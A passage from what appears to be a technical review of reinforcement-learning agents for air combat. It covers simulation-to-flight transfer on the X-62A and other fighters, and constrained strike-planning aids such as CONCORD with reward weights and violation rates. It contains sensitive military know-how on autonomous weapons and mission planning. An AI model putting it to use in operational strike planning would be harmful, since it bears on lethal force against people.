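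### Where the gap comes from

The flight model is an obvious source of error. Suppose a simulated fighter turns at 12 degrees per second, but the real one manages only 11.4. After 15 seconds the simulated aircraft has turned half a circle, and the real one is 9 degrees short. The AlphaDogfight gun reached only 1 degree to either side of the nose. An agent that keeps observing its opponent can correct its aim as it turns, so such small errors may do little harm. They matter more when the agent must commit to a manoeuvre in advance, such as a dive that is safe only if the real aircraft can pull up as hard as the simulated one.

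Delay can spoil a policy even if the flight model is perfect. In a simulator, a command may take effect at once, whereas in an aircraft the sensors, computer and control surfaces all take time. Suppose the nose is e degrees off the target, and at each step the agent removes a fraction k of the error it observes. If its observations are one step old, the error follows

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_{t-1}$$

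The table shows what happens to an agent that starts 4 degrees off target.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects everything (k = 1), no delay | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects everything (k = 1), one-step delay | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Corrects a quarter (k = 0.25), one-step delay | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Training without the delay would favour the agent that corrects the whole error, because it gets on target in one step. In the real aircraft, which has the delay, that agent would swing from side to side forever, while an agent that makes smaller corrections would settle on the target.

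Real sensors add errors and may not provide all the information that the simulator did. A passive infrared sensor measures a target's direction but not, by itself, its distance. A target 20 km away crossing at 200 m/s and one 40 km away crossing at 400 m/s both move across the sensor's view at about 0.6 degrees per second. An agent that always received the exact distance in training never had to tell such targets apart without it.

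Other aircraft can also behave differently from their simulated versions. A real pilot may try something that no training opponent did, or turn away early for safety when a simulated opponent would have continued.

### From the simulator to a live opponent

Developers can prepare an agent for some of these differences by varying the simulator during training, a method called *domain randomisation*. The agent then learns the policy that does best on average over many versions of the simulated world:

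$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\bigl[J(\pi,\xi)\bigr]$$

Here ξ is a set of simulator settings, such as drag, delay and sensor noise, p gives the probability of each set, and J is the expected total reward of policy π under those settings.

In the minimum-altitude example, an aircraft descending at 150 m/s needed 375 m to pull out at 30 m/s², and more if its real pull-up was weaker. An agent trained on every value from 24 to 36 m/s², with a heavy penalty for crashing, would learn to allow about 469 m. This is safer but gives up 94 m of usable height if the aircraft can manage 30 m/s². The method also covers only the variations its designers thought to include.

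Before the first flight, engineers usually test the agent on the computer that will run it in the air. This can expose delays and rounding differences like those that changed the results of Lockheed Martin's simulated fights.

An agent flying a real aircraft can face opponents that exist only in a computer. In a *live-virtual-constructive* test, real aircraft share a scenario with people in simulators and with computer-generated forces. The air, the engine and the delays are real, but the aircraft cannot collide with a simulated opponent, and the computer can give the agent that opponent's exact position.

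Lockheed Martin (2024) reported flights of this kind in a University of Iowa L-29 jet. An agent fought a virtual opponent in eight test cases per flight, including head-on fights, supporting a missile and escaping one. The agent commanded only heading, speed and altitude, which is easier to transfer from simulation than moving the control surfaces.

In December 2025, the US Navy and the American company Shield AI flew two BQM-177A target drones in a live-virtual-constructive test off California (Shield AI, 2026). The company's Hivemind software controlled both. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, quotes a team leader who called it the first fully autonomous mission "beyond the visual range of the remote-control operator". Here the phrase means that the operator could not see the drone, not that an enemy was far away.

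A live opponent comes last, usually with pilots aboard both aircraft.

### The X-62A dogfights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme flew its AI agents on a real aircraft, the X-62A, or VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that AI first flew the aircraft in early December 2022, a little over two years after the AlphaDogfight final. By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights for the programme, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and that month it flew against a live opponent.

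Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the Air Force's own account, that the teams made more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes between flights, or about 4,800 per flight. Kohler does not separate changes to the agents from changes to the software around them. Engineers got from simulation to a real dogfight in less than a year of testing and repair, but the flights do not show that an agent can go straight from its simulator into a fight.

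Search, the test pilot who built the Tunnel simulator, adds that the programme fixed the observations, actions, task and training method for the teams. One team trained an unusual kind of neural network, a *liquid time-constant network*, and had it flying within six months. The fixed conditions probably helped, and a team that also had to choose its own sensors and tasks might need longer.

The opponents were F-16s with human pilots. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 m) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

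The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI in these dogfights, but the dogfights took up only some of the 21 flights. Even if nobody had used the switch on any of the 21, the true rate of switch-offs could still be as high as 13 per cent per flight, by the same calculation that gave 59 trials for a 5 per cent limit.

The 2,000-foot distance also affects what the flights can show about tactics. Kohler does not name the rules for the fights, but the distance suggests a wider safety margin than the 500 feet used in ordinary training. If the aircraft closed at 1,200 miles per hour, a perfect head-on pass would do 0.71 units of damage under the AlphaDogfight formula if the attacker continued to 500 feet, but only 0.11 if it broke off at 2,000 feet. Such a margin would practically rule out Falco's head-on attack, as a collision monitor would.

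Kohler's account gives no wins or losses, so readers can't use it to check the 5–0 result from 2020 or any simulated win rate. It quotes Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, as saying that focusing on dogfighting "misses the point", because the aim was to find a way to test AI in the air.

DARPA's *ACE* reports that the tests continued in 2024. On 2 May, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of an AI-controlled fighter jet as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights by AI as routine.

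### Escaping a simulated missile

A later X-62A project, HAVE REMY, set out to test the simulation-to-reality gap itself. In 2025, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin trained agents to escape surface-to-air missiles. Aerospace America describes the steps:

1. Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and trained them in simple, randomised simulations.
2. The best agents moved on to more accurate simulators. In the last one, students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in flight.
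3. At least five agents went on to about half a dozen real flights in the autumn.
4. The crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control.
5. The test ended when the agent had escaped the missile, the missile had hit it, or the aircraft had exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took over.

Everything about the missile was simulated, including the warning. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes the AI as detecting the missile, but the agent did not have to find a real missile with a sensor. The flights therefore tested the simulator's model of the aircraft but not its model of the missile. If the simulated missile lost too little speed in turns, as the one in BVR Sim does, an agent could fly a real F-16 well and still have learned the wrong way to escape.

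The agents mostly flew as expected, for example by rolling upside down and pulling, or by weaving. But one surprised the crew by banking right to turn left and pushing the nose away, which lifted them out of their seats. It then dived. James Wang, a flight test engineer aboard, called one flight "extremely nauseating". A ground simulator can show such a manoeuvre but cannot reproduce sustained negative g, so pilots who approve it there may reject it in the air. The manoeuvre would matter less in an uncrewed aircraft if the airframe and engine could tolerate it.

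Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and "robust sim-to-real transfer". The company's engineers could reproduce an agent's in-flight behaviour in their simulator, correct the software and update the aircraft within hours. The Aviationist (2026) found it unclear whether the project repeated this loop or followed a single path from training to flight.

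If engineers adjust a simulator until it reproduces a flight, they can't use that same flight to measure the gap between simulation and reality. They need to predict a later flight before it happens. The project also tried out software that monitors how closely agents' performance in the air matches their performance in simulation. Those measurements would be more useful to outsiders than a description of the agents as "robust".

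The participants did not judge success by whether the agents escaped, because some scenarios were impossible to survive. This is reasonable for a test of transfer from simulation to real aircraft, but it does not show how well the agents would protect an aircraft.

### Intercepts with a real sensor

Until 2026 the X-62A agents relied largely on simulated information about their targets. In 2025, Search wrote that the aircraft lacked real-world sensors, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air combat.

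Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent flying the X-62A intercepted a T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights. An infrared pod on the X-62A, supplied by a project called HAVE HEAT, tracked the T-38 and passed its data to the agent, which steered into position. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* confirms that the target aircraft had a crew. The flights took place in April, and the Air Force and Lockheed Martin announced the results on 4 August.

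The aircraft, sensor and target in this test were all real, so it is better evidence than the earlier flights that an agent can cope with imperfect measurements. But an intercept is only the approach to a fight, and the announcement does not describe the T-38 trying to escape or shoot back.

Lockheed Martin also does not give the number of failed attempts. If there were none, the 27 successes would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least 89 per cent under the same conditions. If eight other attempts failed, the observed success rate would be 77 per cent.

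The Test Pilot School flew a second project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, the same month. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the project put another company's agent into the aircraft and tested rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. The two projects completed their ground tests within three months.

### VENOM and AIR

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, so success in it does not show that an agent will work in an ordinary fighter. Policies can be sensitive to a change of aircraft. In Sun and Tan's simulations, their F-16 policy won no fights in an F-22 with the wrong autopilot settings.

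DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an AI agent was controlling a standard F-16 in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft is one of several that the VENOM programme has modified. An added kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and a pilot aboard can take control by flipping a switch. DARPA describes no opponent, so the announcement is evidence that an agent can be connected to an F-16, but not that it can win a fight.

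The VENOM jets will next serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which focuses on multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. Search lists three problems that AIR plans to study: partial observability, uncertainty and *concept drift*, a change in conditions after training. If an enemy introduces a new missile, for example, a distance the agent learned to treat as safe may no longer be safe.

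DARPA says that AIR will make models faster to develop and better at prediction, but its July announcement does not describe how the models will represent uncertainty. A common approach, which AIR may or may not use, is to build several models that all fit the available data. If five missile models all predict a hit from 40 km, but only two do from 70 km, the agent can treat the longer shot as doubtful. With a single model, the agent would get one answer at each distance and no sign of that doubt. However, five models built from the same wrong assumption could agree on a wrong prediction.

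### Uncrewed fighters and the Gripen E

The US Air Force is also testing software in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, uncrewed fighters meant to work with crewed ones. One of them is Anduril's YFQ-44A, now called the FQ-44A. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the aircraft switched between Hivemind and Anduril's own Lattice software during one flight.

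On 26 October, two FQ-44As flew in formation under Hivemind over the Nevada Test and Training Range and carried out coordinated manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026, *FQ-44A Fury*, a Greek report). Military Times' *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026) calls the flight a first. The flight shows that the software can coordinate two real aircraft, but not that it can win a fight, because choosing the right manoeuvre against an enemy who reacts is harder than flying a coordinated one. Hivemind is a whole package of autonomy software, so its flights are evidence about trained policies only where a trained policy made the decisions.

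The same type of aircraft, the YFQ-44A, had separately fired a real AIM-120 missile at a digital target, with human oversight of the launch, according to a July 2026 U.S. Air Force notice. In HAVE REMY, by contrast, the target aircraft was real and the missile was simulated. Data from a launch at a digital target could help engineers check a simulated missile's speed and range, but cannot show whether the missile would have hit a real aircraft that dodged or jammed it.

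In Europe, the German company Helsing flew its agent Centaur on Saab's Gripen E fighter in May and June 2025, with a real Gripen D as the opponent on the third flight. Saab has since flown its own agents on the Gripen E. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, published on 11 November 2026, reports that one of them controlled the aircraft in scenarios beyond visual range after the agents had flown millions of hours in simulation. Saab calls this skill "validated under real flight conditions". The article doesn't give the number of flights, the opponents or the results, so it supports only the claim that Saab's agent can steer an operational fighter through such a scenario.

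*USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported on 3 December that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had just left for Exercise Emerald Flag in Florida, their first large exercise with crewed fighters.

### Which simulation claims the flights support

The flights are strong evidence that policies trained in simulation can control a real fighter through hard manoeuvres. HAVE HEAT extends that evidence to steering by live sensor data. The flights provide little support for claims about fighting, as the last column of the table shows.

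| Test | Real | Simulated or not described | Figures needed to judge the fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Aircraft, crewed F-16 | Weapons | Wins, losses and starting positions |
| HAVE REMY, 2025 | Aircraft | Missile and its warning | Escape rate, with impossible cases listed |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Aircraft, infrared sensor, crewed T-38 | Weapons | Failed attempts and the target's manoeuvres |
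| VENOM, July 2026 | Aircraft | Opponent | Results of any fights |
| Saab's agent, 2026 | Aircraft | Opponent and weapons | Number of flights, opponents and outcomes |

Simulated win rates, kill ratios and missile escape rates therefore still need confirmation from published flight data. Any claim that an agent has found a better tactic also needs it, because the advantage may come from a simulated weapon that the flights also used.

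The most useful data would pair each flight with a prediction. Before take-off, the team would run the same agent from the same starting position in the simulator and record the expected path and result. After the flight, it would publish the prediction and the flight data, along with every software change made between the two runs. A close match between the predicted and actual paths would support the simulator's flight model, and similar results would support the simulated win rate, at least against that opponent.

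Even then, measuring a small gap would take many flights. Suppose a simulator predicts that agents will escape 80 per cent of missiles, and in flight tests they escape 74 out of 100. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the real rate could match the prediction or fall well short of it. If the tests were divided equally among five agents, the margin for an agent with the same escape rate would be about 19 points.

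## Use in mission planning, decision support and operations analysis

Test flights can reduce uncertainty about how an aircraft moves, but nobody can rehearse a mission against the real enemy. People who plan missions or compare forces therefore depend on simulations in which the enemy's behaviour is largely a guess.

### Advice and analysis

*Decision support* is advice on a particular decision, such as which route a strike should take. *Operations analysis* compares aircraft, tactics or force sizes over many simulated runs, usually long before any combat.

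These uses require different kinds of accuracy from a simulator. A commander who accepts at most a 5 per cent risk of losing an aircraft needs an accurate estimate of that risk, while an analyst comparing options mainly needs the simulator to rank them correctly. If the simulator overstates every option's success rate by 10 percentage points, the analyst's ranking does not change, but the commander may approve a plan that is too dangerous.

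Advice given during an operation also has to arrive in time. Bagci and colleagues cite Deep Green, a 2008 concept for simulating the possible futures of an operation under way and alerting the commander when events depart from the plan. Analysts have more time and can run simulations overnight. One analysis ran the wargame *Command* 100 times for each combination of settings. With 100 runs per option and success rates near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between two options is about 14 percentage points.

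Li and Castor (2026) tested four kinds of machine-learning model on predicting outcomes and tactical errors in simulated two-against-two intercepts flown by autonomous agents for DARPA's AIR programme. In *Advancing Military Decision Support*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2025) propose using reinforcement learning in simulation to check operational plans for the German armed forces.

### How the enemy's policy can reverse a ranking

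In a hypothetical example, an air force can buy either a longer-range missile for its four fighters or two more fighters armed with the old one. An analyst simulates enemy raids for each option and records the share that the fighters stop.

| Option | Enemy always presses on | Enemy turns away, then returns |
|---|---|---|
| Longer-range missile | 80% | 55% |
| Two more fighters | 70% | 65% |

The missile is better by 10 points against an enemy that keeps advancing. But if the enemy turns away at the first launch, the long shots run out of energy. When the enemy returns, the four fighters are short of missiles while the larger force still has some left, so the extra fighters are better by 10 points.

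If the enemy presses on in a share q of its raids, the missile stops 55 + 25q per cent of all raids and the extra fighters stop 65 + 5q per cent. The two are equal when q is 0.5, so the missile stops more raids only if the enemy presses on in more than half of them. More runs against the same simulated enemy can't show how often a real one would press on.

The enemy may also adapt to what the air force buys. It does better by turning away whichever option the air force chooses, so an analyst who expects it to adapt should prefer the extra fighters, which then stop 65 per cent of raids, compared with 55 per cent for the other option. In a larger study, the analyst could train a new opponent against each option. Such an opponent may fly better than the real enemy would, so the analyst should treat the results as the pessimistic end of a range.

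Training against a fixed opponent can also distort the behaviour of the analyst's own agents. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may have overfitted to opponents that never adapt. An analyst who used those agents to compare two missiles might be measuring which missile better suits a tactic that works only against those opponents.

### Validating a model for a purpose

Armed forces use three terms when deciding whether to rely on a simulation. *Verification* checks that the program does what its designers specified, and includes both ordinary testing and formal proof. *Validation* checks that the model represents the real world closely enough for its intended use. *Accreditation* is an official decision that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. The US Defense Department's Instruction 5000.61 defines the terms roughly this way.

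An agent can be good enough for one purpose and misleading for another. An agent whose manoeuvres instructors rate as realistic may suit a lesson on intercepts. But those ratings don't show how many losses a real enemy would accept before turning back, and that number could decide the result of a simulated campaign.

Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, recommend choosing measures of performance, effectiveness and suitability for each command process. For a route planner, these could be how long it takes, how many losses it prevents and whether tired staff can use it correctly.

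Validating a simulated enemy is harder than validating a simulated missile, because engineers can test-fire a missile. Pilots can judge whether the enemy's behaviour looks plausible, as they did for Dantas and colleagues' agents, but that group had no real flight data for comparison. An analyst can still test whether a conclusion about which option is better holds across several plausible enemies. If it doesn't, the better option depends on the enemy.

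A retrained policy may make different choices from the old one even if the method and simulator are the same, so an accreditation should name the policy version and the range of scenarios it covers.

Some official rules cover weapons but not planning aids. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous verification and realistic testing of autonomous weapon systems, but a program that only proposes plans is not itself a weapon system. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Methods for testing learned policies are also still new. In *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed describe their review of 49 studies, published up to May 2025, as the first on the subject.

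### RAND's early experiments

In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020), Zhang, Xu and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, tried machine learning for air mission planning. They connected learning programs to AFSIM, the US military simulator. In highly simplified attacks on air defences, the strike aircraft learned to take advantage of jammers and decoys.

Training was inefficient and sometimes collapsed, although PPO reduced that problem. RAND's team could not say how much computing power a realistic mission with dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile sites would need. Air forces have also flown too few missions against air defences to provide the amount of data that machine learning normally uses. Virtually all of those missions succeeded, so the records contain almost no examples of failure.

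In a later RAND study, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) compared AI with conventional optimisation for routing aircraft through enemy defences and found that AI typically did worse. This is unsurprising for a fixed, well-defined problem, the kind optimisation methods are designed for. A trained policy has the advantage when a new missile site appears mid-mission, because it can suggest a change within seconds. The study recommends using the policy for that first response while people work out a better plan by their usual methods.

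### CONCORD's plans and rewards

CONCORD, which Bagci and colleagues presented in November 2026, plans a whole strike before take-off. The policy makes one decision, and a script then flies the mission in *Command*. The decision has six parts:

- whether a separate flight attacks the air defences before the strike, at the same time or not at all
- which of 12 routes the strike aircraft take
- which of 12 routes the other flight takes
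- whether to use close-in or long-range weapons
- whether decoys fly ahead
- what share of the main air defences may survive for the strike to go ahead, from none to all in steps of a quarter

This gives 3 × 12 × 12 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 8,640 plans. Of these, 2,304 amount to standing down, because they require the defences to be weakened but send nobody to attack them.

The reward is

$$R = 0.40S + 0.35V - 0.10E - 0.08\min(U/u^*,1) - 0.05F + 0.02T$$

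S is the share of the target value destroyed, and V is the share of crewed aircraft that survive. E is the share of the mission that crewed aircraft spend within range of working defences. U is the number of uncrewed aircraft lost, u* is the number of such losses allowed, and F is the average share of fuel used. T is 1 if the aircraft release their weapons in time and 0 otherwise.

In one test, four F-15Es destroyed 94 per cent of the target value at an air base, and every aircraft returned. The positive terms in the reward add up to 0.40 × 0.94 + 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.746. Penalties for exposure and fuel subtracted 0.02, so the reward was 0.726. Standing down gives a reward of about 0.34, almost all of it for keeping the aircraft.

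These weights place little value on crews. Losing one of six aircraft lowers the score by about 0.058, which destroying an extra 15 per cent of target value more than offsets. A mission that destroyed every target and lost every aircraft could score up to 0.42, more than standing down. The group fixed the weights before the experiments and relied on separate limits to protect the crews. A mission breaks a limit if fewer than 90 per cent of the crewed aircraft survive, if a survivor returns with less than 15 per cent of its fuel, or if a crewed aircraft enters closed airspace. Each mission has only four or six crewed aircraft, so losing one breaks the survival limit.

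### Three meanings of a limit

Requiring plans to respect these limits can mean three things. If a limit can be checked in advance, a program can remove every plan that breaks it, such as one whose strike route crosses closed airspace. If violations depend on how the mission unfolds, the planner can cap the violation rate either on average across all scenarios or in each scenario separately.

Bagci and colleagues show the difference with two equally likely situations, A and B. In both, a risky plan earns 1.0 and breaks a limit 60 per cent of the time. A cautious plan earns 0.8. It never breaks a limit in A but breaks one 10 per cent of the time in B. Deferring the mission earns 0.3 and never breaks a limit.

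| Rule | Choice in A | Choice in B | Average reward | Highest violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Risky | Risky | 1.00 | 60% |
| At most 5% on average | Cautious | Cautious | 0.80 | 10% |
| At most 5% for the plan chosen in each situation | Cautious | Defer | 0.55 | 0% |
| Same rule, but the cautious plan's safety in A is unproven | Defer | Defer | 0.30 | 0% |

The average rule permits the cautious plan in every situation because the plan's average risk, (0 + 10)/2, is exactly 5 per cent. However, a commander in situation B would face a 10 per cent risk, twice the accepted level.

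A limit on each situation's overall violation rate is slightly less strict than the third row suggests. A planner could use the cautious plan in half of the B missions and defer the rest, for a violation rate of 5 per cent in B and an average reward of 0.675.

In the last row, a good plan exists in A, but the agent hasn't collected the 59 trials without a violation that would show the plan is safe enough. It therefore defers everywhere, which gives it a perfect safety record. That record alone can't distinguish this agent from one facing an impossible mission.

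### The scenarios and the learning methods

The five scenarios use real terrain and fictional sides.

| Scenario | Strike aircraft | Target | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Pan | 4 F-15Es | Aircraft shelters | Several older air defences |
| Basin Ridge | 4 F-16s | A long-range missile battalion | Even the long-range weapon needs release inside the enemy's range |
| Narrow Sea | 4 Typhoons | A coastal command bunker and two other sites | A frigate near the direct route, and some closed airspace |
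| North Fell | 4 F/A-18s | Command bunkers | A closed border and radars that may stay silent |
| Long Reach | 2 B-2s | Ammunition stores | An uncertain missile-site position |

The group compared seven learning methods. Plain PPO pursued only the reward. PPO-Lag added a penalty that rose when violations were too frequent, and PPO-Lag+M also removed strike routes through closed airspace. CPO and FOCOPS used other ways to limit the average violation rate. ASCPO tried to limit an upper estimate of it. The group's own method, HardNet-PPO, aimed to keep every scenario within 5 per cent:

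1. Five neural networks estimate each plan's risk from the missions flown so far.
2. The program approves a plan if even the most pessimistic estimate is at most 5 per cent and the strike route avoids closed airspace. Standing down always has approval.
3. PPO chooses among the approved plans, and every other plan has zero probability.
4. During the first 6,000 missions, the agent may also try unapproved plans, but each violation stops this in the same scenario for about 20 missions.
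5. During the last 2,000 missions, the agent flies only approved plans. The program compares the estimated risks with the results and tightens its approval threshold where necessary.

The last step made a difference in Salt Pan. In one training run, 21 of 400 missions at this stage broke a limit, so the program lowered the threshold from 5 to 1.3 per cent. The recommended plan then broke a limit in 5 of 200 test missions. Approval still depends on learned estimates, so it is a statistical screen and can't guarantee safety.

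The group trained each method three times, with 8,000 missions each time. They then tested each policy on 200 new versions of every scenario, with defences and targets in slightly different places. They tested both the plan the policy rated most highly, which a planning aid would recommend, and plans drawn at random according to the policy's probabilities, which an aid might offer as alternatives.

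### What the tests found

The reward and the share of missions without an attack are for the recommended plans. Aircraft that turned back, were lost on the way or never launched count as making no attack.

| Method | Average reward | No attack, per cent | Limit broken, recommended plans, per cent | Limit broken, sampled plans, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.686 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 42.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.581 | 26.7 | 0.4 | 5.8 |
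| PPO-Lag+M | 0.570 | 20.0 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| CPO | 0.497 | 54.6 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| FOCOPS | 0.500 | 46.7 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| ASCPO | 0.349 | 95.3 | 0.8 | 18.0 |
| HardNet-PPO | 0.574 | 26.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Plain PPO broke a limit in 1,325 (44 per cent) of 3,000 missions with recommended plans. In 1,000 of these, crewed aircraft entered closed airspace, which the reward didn't penalise. In the other 325, crewed aircraft were lost. The 44 per cent rate is therefore partly a result of designers leaving a known rule out of the reward. A simple filter could have removed the forbidden strike routes, but the group didn't test plain PPO with one.

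Limiting the average violation rate hid scenarios with much higher rates. One CPO policy broke limits in 3.4 per cent of all its missions with recommended plans, within the permitted 5 per cent, but every violation occurred in the Salt Pan scenario, where the rate was 17 per cent. A PPO-Lag+M policy averaged 3.9 per cent but reached 19.5 per cent in the Basin Ridge scenario.

HardNet-PPO's observed violation rate stayed within the 5 per cent limit in every scenario and training run, with a maximum of 2.5 per cent for recommended plans and 3 per cent for sampled plans. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound was also within the limit in 27 of 30 tests, and the other three were inconclusive. PPO-Lag and FOCOPS were just as safe for recommended plans, with 12 violations each against HardNet-PPO's 16. HardNet-PPO's clearest advantage was in sampled plans, where the next best method had nearly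 five times as many violations.

The rewards of HardNet-PPO, PPO-Lag and PPO-Lag+M were too close to rank after three training runs. HardNet-PPO earned less reward than plain PPO, and nearly all of the difference came from missions in which it made no useful attack. In the ten combinations of scenario and training run where its plan destroyed a meaningful share of the targets, its reward averaged 0.690, compared with 0.692 for plain PPO in the same ten.

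The group compared the agents with a simple fixed rule that sent the other flight to attack the defences first, took the high-altitude open route furthest from the defences and used long-range weapons. The rule earned 0.488 and broke limits in 31 per cent of missions. It was easy to beat because the group wrote it for earlier scenarios and didn't adapt it to these. They didn't compare the agents with human planners.

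### Why safe agents stood down

HardNet-PPO recommended standing down in two of three runs each in Basin Ridge and Narrow Sea, although safe and effective plans existed in both. Plain PPO found such a plan in two runs in Basin Ridge and one in Narrow Sea.

The training records show why the agent stood down in Basin Ridge. In the two runs that ended this way, it attacked in only 58 and 64 of 1,200 exploratory missions, and 55 and 54 of those attacks broke a limit. In the other run, it happened to find a good plan, releasing glide bombs at low level from the leftmost route. It then attacked without a violation in 397 of its last 400 training missions there.

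Plain PPO found the same plan after a period in which about two-thirds of its missions in the scenario broke a limit. Limiting violations during training makes sense when trials endanger people, but these missions were simulated, so it protected nobody and probably kept the constrained agent from finding a good plan. Designers could instead let an agent explore freely in simulation and apply the limit only to the plans it recommends. Bagci and colleagues suggest directing exploration towards plans of uncertain risk, or allowing more training missions.

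A plan can also be safe but ineffective. In its remaining run in Narrow Sea, HardNet-PPO launched cruise missiles without sending the other flight against the defences. All 200 test missions stayed within the limits, but none destroyed a target. Plain PPO followed the same plan but also sent that flight, and it destroyed 87 per cent of the target value without a violation. The group therefore recommends reporting a tool's violation rate together with how often it stands down and what its attacks achieve.

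The CONCORD policies mostly didn't adapt their plans within a scenario, although RAND's team had expected trained algorithms to adapt fairly easily to changes in the number and position of forces. In 72 of 105 tests of recommended plans, a policy gave the same plan for all 200 versions of a scenario. One PPO-Lag+M policy used the same plan in all five scenarios. It was safe in four, but in Basin Ridge it broke a limit in 153 of 200 missions. The tests only moved the defences around within familiar scenarios, so they don't show what a policy would recommend in a new one.

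All the results also come from one simulator, and agreement between training and testing can't validate *Command*'s simulated missiles or the enemy's reactions. The study still sets a useful standard for reporting, because it states operational limits and tests how often its plans break them on unseen cases. Bagci and colleagues know of no previous study in this field that does both. The earlier work they cite includes a 2026 systematic review of reinforcement learning for defence decision support by Schadd, Berman and colleagues.

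### A language-based aid

MATE (Mission Assistant for Training and Evaluation), from October 2026, answers questions about tactics but doesn't generate plans. Dantas designed it to work without an internet connection so armed forces could use it with secret manuals. It splits a manual into short passages, finds the five that best match a question and gives up to 4,000 characters of them to a language model, which writes the answer.

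Three Brazilian fighter pilots, who averaged 933 flight hours, rated three language models' answers from 1 to 5. The models answered five questions from one chapter of a published book on fighter tactics.

| Model | Average rating | Weaknesses of a formation | Innovation of a later tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.13 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 4.40 | 3.00 | 4.67 |

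The ratings can't establish which model is best. Mistral and Llama received the same average on four of the five questions, and on the fifth Mistral's three ratings totalled only four points more than Llama's. Three pilots and one chapter are also too small a sample to represent an air force and its manuals.

Every pilot gave every model a 3 on the question about a formation's weaknesses. All three models received the same passages, so the search probably missed something important. The character limit may have contributed, since only about three of the five passages fit in full.

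All three pilots gave the response time the highest score compared with looking up the answer by hand, but the test didn't measure whether they made better decisions or would notice a confidently stated error about a chapter they didn't know well.

### The case for planning aids

Speed is also a main attraction of planning aids. In autumn 2025, the US Air Force gave planning problems to AI tools from six companies and to military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the humans' plans. People took about 19 minutes per plan, and the tools were up to 90 per cent faster.

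The comparison favoured the tools in several ways. It set the best of six tools against the human participants as a group. The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training, put them under time pressure and gave them about 20 pages of new material. The tools received the same briefing, but the company behind the best one had cleaned up the data and reworked the text so its program could read both. Staff working on a familiar mission with their usual data might do much better.

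The result still matters because real crises can also be unfamiliar and rushed. The best tool retained every missile range and probability in the briefing, while people forgot or confused them. Colonel John Ohlund, the Air Force officer in charge, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating plans was only one of 13 steps towards producing an executable one.

Reinforcement learning is also opaque, a limitation for military use that *Military Decision Support with Actor and Critic Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Ma, 2024) particularly emphasises. A CONCORD plan is easier to check than a dogfighting policy because a planner can read its six choices, but it doesn't show why the agent rejected the other 8,639 possible plans.

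### When planners rely on a tool too much

Users of a tool that is nearly always right get little practice in catching its mistakes. If 97 per cent of its plans are sound and errors occur independently, a planner has a 54 per cent chance of seeing 20 sound plans in a row. Checking the next one will then seem like a waste of time, especially under pressure. Skipping the check becomes dangerous if the next problem is unlike the earlier ones and the tool is more likely to get it wrong.

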